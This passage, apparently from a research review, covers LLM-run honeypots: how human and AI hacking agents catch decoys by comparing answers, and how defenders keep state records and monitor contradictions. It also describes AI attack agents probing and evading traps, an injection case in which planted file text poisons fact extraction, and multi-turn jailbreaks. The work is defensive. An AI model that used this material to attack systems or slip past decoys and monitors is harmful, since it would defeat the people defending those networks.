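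### Repetition, cross-checking and checking after a change

An attacker finds a contradiction by comparing answers, and there are several ways for two answers to be comparable.

Attackers can test for a decoy by repeating a command and comparing the outputs. The size of an untouched file should be the same in both, but the time and processor load should change. A model that writes every answer afresh is more likely to alter details that should stay the same, while software that replays stored answers is more likely to repeat details that should have changed.

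An attacker can cross-check a defender's answers by asking about two facts that depend on each other, such as the size of the backup file and the disk space in use. Each question looks harmless by itself, and the defender may not notice that the second checks the answer to the first. A mismatch is weaker evidence of fabrication when the facts can legitimately differ, as with a sparse file, which can use less disk space than its listed size.

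Attackers have more control over a check when they change something themselves and then look at the result, because they know what should follow. If they create a file, it should be there later. They don't need to trust anything the defender said before. But a missing file doesn't prove the system is a decoy, since another user or an automatic clean-up could have removed it.

Fixed lures, which no model writes during the attack, can fail such comparisons too. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, the attack program ARTEX came to treat a web page as suspicious because it returned the same secret every time and reported success for a request that should have failed. In another run, it found a page that returned the same block of credentials whenever a request resembled a common attack. These answers were too alike for a working system, though they did not contradict each other.

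### Human attackers and shelLM

*VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025) tested shelLM, a honeypot, or decoy system, that uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 to imitate a Linux command line. The experiment involved 89 people from a university computer security class that was also taught online. The researchers randomly gave 46 of them a real Ubuntu Linux system and 43 the decoy, and told everyone in advance that the system might be a honeypot. Participants had to steal a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key without being detected, then say whether they thought the system was real.

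Of the participants who faced the decoy, 13 (30.2%) thought it was real, compared with 16 (34.8%) of those on the real system. In groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants called the system a honeypot 60 times, and they were wrong half the time.

The 30% figure more likely means that the decoy was almost indistinguishable from the real machine than that it fooled few people, but the warning and the setting had made everyone suspicious. Sladić and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that without this bias about half the participants would have called the system they used real. They think the share would have been higher for Ubuntu than for shelLM because some of shelLM's responses were obviously wrong.

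The results give examples of participants' reasons but no counts. One person who recognised the decoy wrote that "some commands worked only sometimes", which could describe a contradiction. Others mentioned a command that gave a partial answer and a shortcut they could not set up. One or two commands can reveal such faults of output or function. Participants who wrongly suspected the real machine of being a decoy thought the task was too easy or that too many files had tempting names. The results do not include session lengths, so they cannot show whether people noticed more contradictions as a session went on.

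### AI agents in *Honeyval*

*Honeyval* covers long sessions better. It set AI hacking agents against imitations of 16 web applications. Each agent received a description of the application and a goal, such as deleting a database table, and could stop if it thought the target was a honeypot. The agents also attacked real versions of the same applications, to measure false alarms. *Honeyval* tested four agents against five decoy models, with five runs of each combination on each application.

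On average, the agents recognised the AI-run decoys in 24% of sessions. They recognised simple rule-based decoys far more often. The agents flagged every AI-run decoy more often than the real applications, so they had some ability to tell them apart. The margin was small for Google's Gemini CLI, which in one test flagged 33% of sessions with a decoy and 26% of sessions with a real application. If decoys and real applications were equally common, only 56% of the sessions it flagged would involve a decoy.

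Each agent had longer sessions with the AI-run decoys than with the rule-based ones. Anthropic's Claude Code sent an average of 39.9 requests to the rule-based decoys and 78.2 to 115.6 to the AI-run ones, depending on the model. A simpler agent running on Gemini 3 Flash sent 12.1 to the rule-based decoys and 56.9 to 92.5 to the AI-run ones.

The developers then read the agents' logs and found that agents commonly cited inconsistent behaviour by the application and replies that conflicted with earlier requests. They also repeatedly cited slow replies and timeouts. These are the agents' own explanations, reported without counts, but an experiment with modified decoys supports the one about inconsistency. One modification used a model to judge whether each request needed the session's history, and included the history only if it did. Another reused replies from other experiments when a request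 was repeated. The table shows the results against Gemini CLI.

| Decoy | Detected | Reply time | Functional tests passed | Requests per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 38% | 2.5 s | 97% | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, history sometimes left out | 66% | 8.8 s | 61% | 110.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reused replies | 59% | 2.5 s | 81% | 77.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, full history | 50% | 0.6 s | 89% | 82.2 |
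| DiffusionGemma, history sometimes left out | 82% | 0.9 s | 28% | 130.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, reused replies | 79% | 0.2 s | 81% | 78.8 |

Leaving out history made the Gemini decoy much slower, so the delay could explain its higher detection rate. Reusing replies raised detection by 21 points with Gemini and by 29 points with DiffusionGemma, a fast model that the developers ran on their own hardware. Delay can't explain those increases, because reuse left Gemini's speed unchanged and made DiffusionGemma faster. A reply reused from another session describes that session's data, so it is likely to conflict with what the agent has already seen or changed.

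The modified decoys also failed more of the functional tests, which send ordinary requests and check the results, so some of the extra detections may come from replies that were wrong rather than contradictory. This result is still the best available evidence that contradictions expose decoys, although it comes from one agent that often raised false alarms.

### Questionnaires with planted traps

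*Honeyquest* (2024) tested whether attackers recognise traps, using questionnaires instead of live systems. Its 47 participants, 35 professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions, looked at parts of web applications that contained real weaknesses and planted traps. They fell for the traps about 37% of the time, and the traps reduced their chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%.

Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai repeated the exercise with 21 AI models in *Honeyquest for LLMs*. According to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's white paper on the study, the models made 10,962 decisions on 174 queries, or three per model and query. They took the bait 78.5% of the time, and even the most cautious model took it 61% of the time. The models were also better than people at finding real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%), so they were not just worse at the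 task.

The models often attacked even when their reasoning expressed suspicion. When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model fell for it 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% of its reasoning and fell for 68% of the traps.

One of the white paper's examples casts some doubt on this comparison. Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as traps, then attacked a different line that it called a genuine target. That line was also a trap, but the model had not recognised it as one. If the 73.4% includes many such cases, the gap between what models recognise and what they do is smaller than it looks. A questionnaire also has no alarm to set off, so a model loses nothing by marking a suspicious line.

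Neither study used multi-turn sessions. Each query presented material to inspect, and nobody could ask a follow-up question, so contradictions between turns played no part in the results. These two studies measure how people and models respond to suspicious-looking items, whereas *Honeyval* measures whether an agent works out that a whole system is fake. An agent may do badly on one kind of test and well on the other.

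It is hard to say whether people or AI agents are better at detecting decoys, because no study here tested both on the same AI-run decoy over a long session. People were more cautious about bait, but in the shelLM experiment they were so cautious that their verdicts were almost useless. The agents in *Honeyval* raised fewer alarms, but they faced different decoys and had a different task.

### What one exposed falsehood does to trust

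An oddity in one answer gives an attacker reason to doubt the server's other answers, because they all come from the same source. That reason is weaker if real servers often produce the same oddity. By Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the odds that the server is a decoy by how many times more likely the oddity is on a decoy than on a real server.

Suppose the attacker initially puts the chance that the server is a decoy at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the mismatch is ten times as likely on a decoy as on a real server, the odds rise to 10 to 9, or 53%. A second, independent mismatch of the same strength would raise the chance to 92%. If real servers show the mismatch half as often as decoys do, one mismatch raises the chance only to 18%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why one mismatch may leave an attacker undecided and two can be enough to convince them.

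An attacker who becomes convinced that the defender is fabricating its responses has to reconsider everything they collected earlier. Passwords, user names and the addresses of other machines may all be invented, so the attacker has to check or discard any plans that rely on them.

Honest chatbots also contradict themselves, so an attacker who catches a chatbot in a contradiction cannot be sure that it was lying. But they can discard the answer either way, which makes deliberately false answers a weaker defence.

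ARTEX did not reason like this. Roh and colleagues found a planted secret in the output they extracted from 55 of its 110 valid runs against their decoys. ARTEX never recorded the secret as a finding in 18 of these runs, recorded it but expressed doubt in seven, and reported it as genuine in the other 30. It called some item a decoy or trap in ten runs, but in five of those it still accepted another planted secret. In one of these, it worked out that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file.

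Treating items separately is sometimes sensible. A defender can plant one fake file on a real server, so a fake password does not prove that the server is fake, though it should cast doubt on the rest of the file. Roh and colleagues did not reconstruct the order in which ARTEX found the items, so their results cannot show whether ARTEX trusted the next lure less after exposing one.

Distrust can also help the defender. Bridges and colleagues point out that attackers who know honeypots exist have a reason to check a machine before they use a valuable or secret technique on it, and checking slows them down. In the shelLM experiment, 30 of the 46 people on the real machine thought it was a honeypot. If real attackers were as suspicious, some would leave genuine servers alone.

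### Attackers who never check, or check too late

Most attackers will not find contradictions, because they don't look for them. Sladić and colleagues put ten copies of shelLM on the internet for five days in February 2025. Of the 151 sessions they analysed, 150 were automated. Those sessions contained 276 commands or file transfers, an average of fewer than two each. The only human visitor entered seven commands, apparently to examine the system, and shelLM responded correctly to six.

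Even the longer sessions on the internet contain few chances for a contradiction. HoneyLLM's sessions averaged 5.83 commands, about twice Cowrie's 2.96. At the illustrative risk of 2% per answer, a session of 5.83 commands has about an 11% chance of containing a contradiction.

Short sessions do not prove that nobody noticed the decoy, because an attacker who recognises it at the second command also leaves early, and the log doesn't record why. Bridges and colleagues cite a study in which attackers typically left when a tool did not work or the information they wanted was missing. A defender can mistake these departures for a lack of interest.

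Some attackers notice the contradictions, but after the decoy has already partly served its purpose. A decoy meant to raise an alarm needs only one contact. Roh and colleagues placed a router in front of their web applications that sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy. On one set of tasks, it identified ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds, then sent all of ARTEX's new requests to the copy. Noticing a contradiction later could not undo the alarm. An attacker who realises what has happened could return under a new identity, though, and Roh and colleagues did not test their defence against that.

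Late discovery also matters less when the decoy is meant to occupy the attacker. In *Honeyval*, decoys that sometimes left out the history were detected far more often than ordinary ones, yet they received more requests per session. Instructing the decoys to convince the agent that the application was secure also raised requests from 78.5 to 101.9 and detection from 24% to 45%. The agents may have spent the extra requests investigating the inconsistencies. Those requests still use up the attacker's budget, although they probably reveal less about how the attacker would treat a real target.

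Contradictions do the most damage when the operator wants to study a careful attacker over a long session. Careful attackers are rare on the open internet, but they are the most likely to compare answers, and they may share what they learn. Software that recognises common honeypots already exists, so one person's discovery can help many attackers who would never check for themselves. A model's contradictions are harder to build into such software because they differ from session to session, but attackers could still share a way of questioning the decoy.

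AI agents may not stay as careless as ARTEX was. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* criticises earlier research for often treating an attacker's ability to recognise deception as fixed. *Rouxii* (2026) compares AI attackers that know the common signs of honeypots with attackers that don't, and finds that this knowledge sharply changes how well deception works. A general warning seems to have less effect. Roh and colleagues told ARTEX to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify them, but it still reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 runs.

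## Keeping a record of what has been invented

Attackers catch contradictions by comparing answers. A language model can keep its answers consistent only with facts that it receives and uses, so the basic remedy is to keep a state record and have software give the model the relevant facts from it at every turn.

Many simple decoys keep no such record. *AI-powered honeypots turning the tables on malicious AI agents*, a post from Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes a decoy built from a short program and a few sentences of instructions. These tell GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as the command line of a junior software engineer who is learning Python, or as a smart fridge that keeps notes on its milk. The program adds each command and reply to a list and sends the whole list to the model with the next command. That list is the decoy's only memory, and the program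 discards it when the attacker disconnects. According to the post, a skilled person would quickly see through the decoy, which is meant for AI attackers.

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, argue for the opposite arrangement, in which software holds the facts and the model only puts them into words. They see loss of state under sustained questioning, not loss of fluency, as the main failure of language-model decoys. Their record would cover the files, tools, credentials, services and history that one attacker has seen, along with "semantic commitments", which presumably means any other claims that later answers have to respect.

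*Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* proposes saving the transcript. This is a weaker remedy because the model still has to find the right fact in the transcript and work out whether anything has changed since.

### The loop at each turn

A defender with a state record handles each request in five steps:

1. Classify the request. Software or a small model works out which facts the request concerns, whether it would change any of them, and whether fixed code can answer it.
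2. Fetch the relevant facts from the record.
3. Generate the reply. Either fixed code computes it, or the language model writes it from the request, the fetched facts and the recent conversation.
4. Extract the new facts. These include the changes that the attacker has made and the details that the model has just invented.
5. Store the new facts, then send the reply.

Some designs also check each reply against the record before sending it. The defender has to finish updating the record before it starts on the next request, because an attacking agent can script a burst of requests, and a reply based on an outdated record may contradict the previous one.

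Misclassifying a request can undo the benefit of the other steps. If the software wrongly decides that a request does not depend on earlier facts, the model has to invent an answer, which may contradict them. When the software is unsure whether a fact is relevant, including it is safer.

### HoneyGPT's register and impact scores

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *HoneyGPT*, built an early version of this loop for a decoy command line. For each command, the software assembles a prompt from six parts:

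- the principles, which set out the model's role, the output format, four or five examples, and the current time and start-up time;
- the settings, which describe the hardware and software of the imaginary machine;
- the system state register, a list of the changes that earlier commands have made;
- the history of commands and replies;
- the attacker's new command;
- the "question enhancement", which splits the model's task into three questions.

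The three questions are what the terminal should print, how the command changes the system, and how large its impact is on a scale from 0 to 4. The software sends only the printed output to the attacker. It records the change in the register, and the command and reply in the history. A single call to the model therefore generates the reply and extracts the new facts. The whole register goes into every prompt, so there is no fetching step.

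The impact factor is 0 for reading a file or displaying system information, 1 for creating a file or installing a tool, and 2 for modifying files or changing folders. Starting a service, downloading a file or gaining higher privileges scores 3. Deleting files or changing a password scores 4.

After each command, the software multiplies every stored score by a *weaken factor*, *w*, which is less than 1, so that older commands count for less. When the prompt is close to its length limit, the software deletes the exchange with the lowest score from the history. It never prunes the register, which Wang and colleagues expect to stay well below the limit.

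They want a new command to outweigh a high-privilege command from three steps earlier. The condition printed in the paper, *F*ᵢ₊₃ · *w*³ > *F*ᵢ, seems to have *w*³ on the wrong side, since the older score is the one that has decayed. With *w*³ on the other side, a new command that scores 1 outweighs a three-step-old command that scores 4 when 1 > 4*w*³, so *w* must be below about 0.63.

### A pruning example

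Suppose *w* is 0.6 and an attacker sends five commands, after which the prompt is too long.

| Command | Original score | Score after the fifth command | Change in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List a folder (the reply shows a 2 GB backup) | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2. Download a program | 3 | 0.39 | The program exists |
| 3. Make the program executable | 2 | 0.43 | The program is executable |
| 4. Read a configuration file | 0 | 0 | None |
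| 5. Create an empty file | 1 | 0.60 | The file exists |

The software deletes the folder listing and the configuration file first. If it still needs more room, it deletes the download next, even though that command had the highest original score.

Losing the download does limited harm, because the register still shows that the program exists. But the attacker may have seen the program's size in the reply, and the register includes that size only if the model put it in its description of the change. Losing the folder listing is worse, because the register has no record of the 2 GB backup.

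A score of 0 stays 0 however recent the command is, so a folder listing from the latest turn would be dropped before an empty file that the attacker created 20 turns earlier. The file's score would have shrunk to less than 0.0001, but not to zero.

Like HoneyLLM's storage rule, the scale measures how much a command would change a real machine, so it does not count the details the model invents when it lists a folder. *HydraPoT* adopts the same scale and also does not update its shared state after a command that scores 0. A decoy should treat the first listing of a folder as a change and store the invented details.

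Wang and colleagues tested HoneyGPT by replaying 160 recorded attack sessions with 1,489 commands in total. With GPT-4, it responded to every command in 99.4% of the sessions, compared with 81.9% for Cowrie. Any reply counted, including an error message, as long as the decoy didn't crash. HoneyGPT also beat Cowrie, and came close to a real machine, on a separate measure of whether replies fitted the logic of an operating system. But the sessions averaged only about nine commands, so the test is weak evidence of how well the register and the pruning work in a long session. Apart from one illustrated attack sequence, the paper doesn't compare HoneyGPT with a version that lacks these features.

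### Answering with fixed code

*LLMHoney* answers common commands, such as those for listing files or showing the system version, from a dictionary of stored replies and sends only the rest to the model. It also keeps a virtual file system and a process table, which lists the programs that are supposedly running, and adds this state to the model's prompt.

A stored reply can become wrong when the system's state changes. For example, a fixed reply to a file-listing command will omit a file that the attacker has just created. To avoid this, the software would have to build the listing from the virtual file system each time, but the paper does not explain how the dictionary and the file system work together.

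The tests do not settle how much the record helps, because they used 138 commands, mostly in isolation. *LLMHoney* compared 13 models with one another, not the same model with and without a virtual file system. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues nonetheless cite it as evidence that moderate-sized models with such a file system are more consistent than a language model alone.

Fixed code is most useful for facts that follow from other facts. It can read the real clock, subtract the start-up time to report how long the server has been running, and add up file sizes. HoneyGPT puts the current time and start-up time into the prompt but leaves the subtraction to the model. Even when a fact has no exact formula, software can narrow the model's choices. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues mention decoys of industrial equipment that give the model past process data, so its invented sensor readings fit the earlier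 ones.

Their own decoy tries fixed code first, then a store of earlier replies, then the model. Across five models, fixed code and better prompts cut the defender's cost per session by about 63% compared with sending every command to a model. This figure does not show whether the decoy's replies were consistent.

| Design | Kept outside the model | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | The conversation, until the attacker disconnects | Every fact and every reply |
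| Wang and colleagues | The machine's settings, a list of changes, part of the conversation | Every reply, the description of each change and its score |
| *LLMHoney* | Stored replies, files and running programs | Replies to less common commands |
| Cantelli-Forti and colleagues, as proposed | Everything that one attacker has seen or changed | The wording of replies that fixed code cannot produce |

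### A record for an invented person

Some decoys imitate a person, and a person's life is harder to reduce to a list of facts than a computer's contents. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that plays potential victims of online scammers. It targets scams such as "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds trust over weeks before trying to get money. During seven weeks in 2025, it talked with 568 scam accounts. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. Scammers typically shared cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts only after 70 messages or more, so a persona had to stay believable that long to collect them.

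The researchers wrote 37 personas. The record for each one holds several kinds of information:

- A fixed biography gives the name, date of birth, home city, family, job, finances and hobbies. The software puts it at the start of every prompt.
- Four pictures show the same invented face. A caption of one picture went into the prompt that produced the biography, so that details such as hair colour would match.
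- Each message carries the persona's local time. In early trials without it, the model said "good morning" in the evening and discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week.
- Each message also names the platform. Without that information, the model tried to send photos through apps on which the system could not send them.
- Captions and transcripts describe the photos, videos and voice messages that the scammer has sent.

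The prompt also contains rules of behaviour, such as working from nine to five on weekdays and apologising after a long silence. Under these rules, the model must not state some facts at all. Several personas share one WhatsApp account, and the model might invent a wrong phone number, so it always asks for the scammer's number and never gives its own.

Details that the model makes up during the chat are harder to keep consistent. In a sample conversation, the persona says it has an iPhone 12, owns "a bit over $300 in bitcoin" and tries to go to bed by 23:00. The model's excuses, such as having forgotten a password or run out of storage, also limit what it can plausibly say later. Spokoyny and colleagues describe no step for extracting and storing such details, so the model has to find them in the conversation. A person reviews each automated conversation at least once every ten scammer messages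 and could catch some mistakes. The evaluation does not count contradictions.

The scammer in that conversation replied that he or she also went to bed around 23:30, so scammers do use small personal details. Still, a persona can be less consistent than a server without seeming fake. The persona added "I think" when it gave its bitcoin balance, and real people misremember such amounts, but a computer doesn't misremember the size of a file.

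### The decoy server with a record

A record would also have prevented the mismatch between the 2 GB backup file and the disk report of 1 GB. Suppose the operator gives the decoy a 20 GB disk, of which the operating system and other files use 6 GB. At turn 4, the attacker lists a folder and the model invents the backup. The software stores the file's location, size and date, and notes that the file is not sparse.

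At turn 12, the attacker copies the backup to another folder. The software checks that there is enough free space (12 GB), allows the copy and stores a second 2 GB file. When the attacker asks about the disk at turn 30, fixed code adds 6, 2 and 2, and the decoy reports 10 GB in use. If the attacker then deletes the copy, the decoy next reports 8 GB.

The result depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the attacker had asked about the disk at turn 2 and been told that 6 GB was in use. The backup has supposedly been there all along, so the model has to fit it within those 6 GB. If the software added it to the total, disk usage would rise by 2 GB although nobody had done anything. The copy at turn 12, however, should increase the total. The record therefore has to show whether the attacker discovered a file or created it. An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by writing out the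 files before the session starts, so that the model has fewer to invent.

A record gives weaker protection if the software only pastes it into the prompt, because the model then has to add the sizes of both files itself and may still report the wrong total.

### Attackers who come back

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each attacker between sessions, so that someone who returns days later finds the same machine with their own changes still in place. Otherwise, an experienced attacker can notice that an uploaded tool is missing, a backdoor has closed, or the server's host key (the cryptographic key that identifies it) has changed.

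Recognising a returning attacker is difficult. The software can compare network addresses, login habits, command sequences and timing, but an attacker can fake any of these. Two attackers treated as one may find each other's files, while a returning attacker treated as new will find that the decoy appears to have been reset. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues therefore want the software to estimate its confidence in each match and to quarantine or merge records when that confidence is low. They have specified this feature but not yet tested it.

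### What a record cannot fix

The most obvious gap in the record is in designs that store only changes, because they omit every detail invented in reply to a command that only reads information. In HoneyGPT's field test, an attacker searched the running programs for the word "miner", apparently to find software that mines cryptocurrency. HoneyGPT returned the kind of result the attacker was looking for, which kept them engaged. Searching the list of programs only reads information, so it should score 0 on Wang and colleagues' scale, and the invented program may never enter the register.

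Storing everything the model invents would be safer but harder. A made-up configuration file might mention a database server, a user name and the date of the last update, and any of these could matter 20 turns later. The simplest precaution is to store the file's whole text so that the attacker sees the same file again, but this doesn't ensure that the database server also appears in the network settings.

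Other facts are recorded incorrectly. In HoneyGPT, the same model writes the reply and describes the change, and nothing checks that description. Liu and colleagues found that models often got an application's new data wrong even when the visible reply was right. Wang and colleagues report that models sometimes return normal-looking results for commands that contain mistakes. If an attacker mistypes a download command and the model reports success, the software records a file that should not exist.

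A wrong entry can do more damage than a forgotten fact, because the software supplies it again at every turn. Attackers could cause such errors, because they write some of the text from which the software extracts facts. For example, they could create a file that looks like a system message, and a careless extraction step might store its contents as facts about the machine. One protection is to let text inside a file change only the record of that file.

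The last weakness is that entries in a record can contradict each other if nobody works out what they imply. For example, one entry may list a 2 GB backup and another a disk with 1 GB in use. Storing each basic fact once and computing the rest avoids this. Software should work out a persona's age from the date of birth, because a stored age would become wrong if the persona had a birthday during a 46-day conversation.

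However, someone has to write a rule for every such consequence. On a real computer, a running program uses memory and processor time, may open a network connection and often writes to a log. Each of these can affect what other commands show. Fixed code can cover the few that attackers check most often. But as operators add more rules, they gradually rebuild an operating system, and at some point it would be easier to run a real one in isolation and accept the cost and risk of a high-interaction honeypot.

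## Checking new answers for contradictions and drift

A language model can contradict an earlier claim even when the software has put that claim in its prompt. Contradiction monitoring uses another program or model to compare each new answer with the earlier claims. Running this check after the answer is sent keeps replies fast, but the attacker will already have received any contradiction the check finds.

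A shared record prevents the simplest contradictions without any monitoring. *HydraPoT* tested 29 pairs of commands in which the first changes the system and the right reply to the second depends on that change. When different responders handled the two commands without sharing a record, the second reply took the change into account 15–17% of the time in three combinations of responders and 79% in a fourth. With the record, it did so every time. Monitoring still has to catch other problems, such as details that never entered the record and facts that conflict only indirectly. *ReconPotBench* (2026) tests for some of these problems by sending a decoy several rounds of the commands that intruders use to explore a machine and measuring whether the things the decoy mentions stay the same from round to round.

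### Rule checks on structured facts

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) grades chatbot conversations by first putting the facts in a standard form. A language model turns each answer into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "backup file, has size, 2 GB". Ordinary software then compares the statements using fixed rules and grades the conversation.

Each statement has a label for the aspect it describes, such as a quantity or an effect, and another for its type, which distinguishes facts from advice and hypotheses. A third label marks the property as exclusive or additive. File size is exclusive because a file has only one size, while group membership is additive because a user can belong to several groups. The software compares statements only if their aspect and type match. It looks for a negation, a pair of opposites, a changed number, or a different object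 for the same relation. A filter lets legitimate revisions through. Each alarm identifies the conflicting statements, so a person can see what triggered it.

Such a rule would catch a backup file that grows from 2 GB to 3 GB for no reason. It would miss the 2 GB file on a disk with 1 GB in use, because the file size and the disk usage have different subjects and each has only one value. Catching that mismatch requires a separate rule about how file sizes relate to disk space, with an exception for sparse files.

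Shil and Samui's method would need two changes for a decoy server. It treats two subjects as the same if their names are similar enough in meaning, so it might confuse two backup files from different weeks. Matching exact file paths would be safer. The filter for revisions would also have to be stricter, because a chatbot may correct itself, but a file's size should change only if something changed the file.

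Extracting the statements is easier when software already controls the layout of a reply. In *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2026) supply the recurring parts of a command's output and let a small model fill in the gaps. In one example, the template contains "size=" and the model writes only "128". They use the method to make the output more accurate and shorten the text the model must generate, but it would also show a checker where the invented value is.

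### Models that label pairs of sentences

Rules work poorly on free text, where a contradiction can be a matter of emphasis. *RankJudge* (2026), a system for generating test conversations, inserts contradictions in which an assistant calls something the primary factor and later calls it one of several factors. *Natural language inference* models are trained on labelled pairs of sentences to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

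The difficulty is the number of pairs of claims to compare. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) found in *VISTA* that 227 chatbot answers contained an average of 3.9 separate claims each. At that rate, the thirtieth answer in a session has to agree with about 113 earlier claims, which takes about 440 comparisons. If the model wrongly reported a contradiction in 0.1% of pairs, independently, 36% of thirtieth answers would trigger a false alarm. Comparing only claims about the same subject would take fewer comparisons, but it would miss conflicts like the one between the backup file and the disk.

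Sentences taken out of a conversation can also lose the context that makes them conflict. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a chatbot claims in one sentence that its brother lives out of town and in another that its brother lives in the city. The claims are compatible if there are two brothers, and only the conversation shows that there is one.

### A second language model as reviewer

A reviewer model can read the whole conversation along with the draft. AdvancedShelLM, a 2026 decoy from the researchers behind shelLM, uses a Worker agent to write each reply and a Manager agent to verify it. According to *HydraPoT*, this verification adds at least one model call per command. The extra delay could reveal the decoy. A one-word verdict is quicker to generate than a reply, but the reviewer still has to process the history.

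Lewis and colleagues tested how well five language models find contradictions in ordinary conversations. Half of the 500 dialogues contained a model-written turn that contradicted an earlier one. GPT-5 did best when it judged each conversation directly. It caught 87% of the contradictions, and 92% of the contradictions it reported were real.

They also tried their own method, VISTA, which splits each answer into claims and checks them against a list of claims from earlier turns. GPT-5 caught only 15% of the contradictions with the list alone and 86% with both the list and the conversation. The list made almost no difference to GPT-5 once it had the conversation, but it helped weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 caught 34% of contradictions with the conversation alone and 61% with both. A state record could therefore help a cheap reviewer model as well as the model that writes the replies.

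Some tests give reasons to distrust small models as reviewers. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave language models contradictory premises. Five instruction-tuned models scored zero at recognising the contradiction, and two larger ones, with 24–27 billion parameters, failed almost completely. The paper suggests they treated the task as an ordinary chain of reasoning to complete. Models trained for reasoning did better but were still far from reliable.

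*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested how well models find contradictions in retrieved documents. The models detected 0.6–45.6% of contradictions within a single document, depending on the model and the instructions, and did much better when two documents contradicted each other. A reviewer might therefore do better if the software gives it the draft and the relevant earlier claims as two separate texts. None of these tests used output from a decoy server, where many contradictions involve numbers and changes of state.

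### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a defender sends 1,000 answers and 2% of them contradict something earlier. A detector that catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of consistent answers will flag 18 of the 20 contradictory answers and 49 of the 980 consistent ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged answers (27%) are real contradictions.

Improving recall, the share of contradictions that the detector catches, would hardly make its flags more reliable. Even if it caught all 20, only 29% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that figure to 65%.

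The next table applies the same calculation to the five reviewers that Lewis and colleagues tested as direct judges. The false-alarm rates are calculated from their published precision and recall, given that half the dialogues were clean. The last two columns assume that the rates for whole dialogues also hold for single answers, which is uncertain.

| Reviewer | Contradictions caught | Clean dialogues flagged | Answers flagged per 1,000 | Real contradictions among them |
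|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 8% | 96 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7% | 83 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 8% | 89 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 35% | 360 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 88% | 877 | 19 |

Llama-3.1-8B caught the most contradictions only because it flagged nearly everything. GPT-5's precision was 92% in the test, where half of the dialogues contained contradictions, but it falls to about 18% here because only 2% of the answers are contradictions.

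Lewis and colleagues saw something similar in a different set of 140 conversations, which they prepared for human annotators. They chose 20 of these because VISTA, running on DeepSeek-V3, had flagged them as containing contradictions. The annotators found only eight contradicted claims in the whole set, so most of those 20 flags were probably false.

A detector's false alarms can be tolerable if responding to them takes little compute. Suppose the defender writes a new draft after each alarm and checks that one too. If 6.7% of drafts are flagged, 1,000 answers take about 2,140 model calls, compared with 1,000 without checking. Nearly all the extra calls are checks rather than rewrites. The operator can reduce them by not checking replies that fixed code has computed from the record.

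### What to do about a contradiction

When the defender catches a contradiction before sending an answer, the best response is to rewrite the answer, since the attacker sees at most a delay. The new draft has to fit the earlier claim, even if that claim was the less plausible of the two, because the attacker has already read it. A false alarm usually only means generating another draft, although the reviewer might also replace a good answer with a worse one.

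If the defender has already sent a contradictory answer, it can still explain the contradiction. For example, if a file has gone missing, a server might show a log entry for a clean-up job that deleted it. This can remove the attacker's suspicion, but it adds new claims that later answers must match. The attacker also has to come across the explanation naturally, since a real command line doesn't explain its output. A chatbot or an invented person can simply admit to a mistake.

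The defender can also leave the contradiction unmentioned. This gives the attacker no new information, and most attackers never compare the two answers. The software still has to decide which version to keep in the record. Returning to the first version can make the second look like a temporary fault, but alternating between them confirms that both are fake.

Ending the session prevents further contradictions but also stops the observation. One dropped connection is common enough to mean little. But if the connection drops every time the attacker asks about disk space, the attacker learns which question the defender cannot answer. Ending sessions automatically is especially wasteful because of false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per answer, 79% of consistent sessions with 30 answers would end early.

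How much a visible contradiction hurts the defender also depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues write the attacker's expected benefit from continuing as *pqV* − *C*, where *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, *q* is how authentic and useful they expect the result to be, *V* is what it is worth to them, and *C* is the cost of the operation. A contradiction lowers *q*. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *C* is $1,000. If the target is worth $10,000, continuing is worthwhile as long as *q* is above 0.2, so one contradiction may not matter. If it is worth $2,500, *q* has to stay above 0.8, and a single contradiction could drive the attacker away. Losing the attacker may be acceptable to an operator who only wants to protect a network, but not to one who wants to study the attacker.

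### Judging the whole conversation

A monitor for erosion compares answers with the defender's rules rather than with the defender's earlier claims. Checking each answer separately can stop forbidden content, but in a gradual attack there are few warning signs before that content appears. The attacker's messages can look harmless even late in an attack, as the simulated user's often did in Salmani and Lewis's experiments. Salmani and Lewis call for safeguards that account for risk building up over turns.

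The first difficulty is deciding what the detector should find. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user tried, and others only if the model gave in. Error rates measured on different datasets are therefore hard to compare. An operator who wants to intervene in time needs a detector that recognises attempts early.

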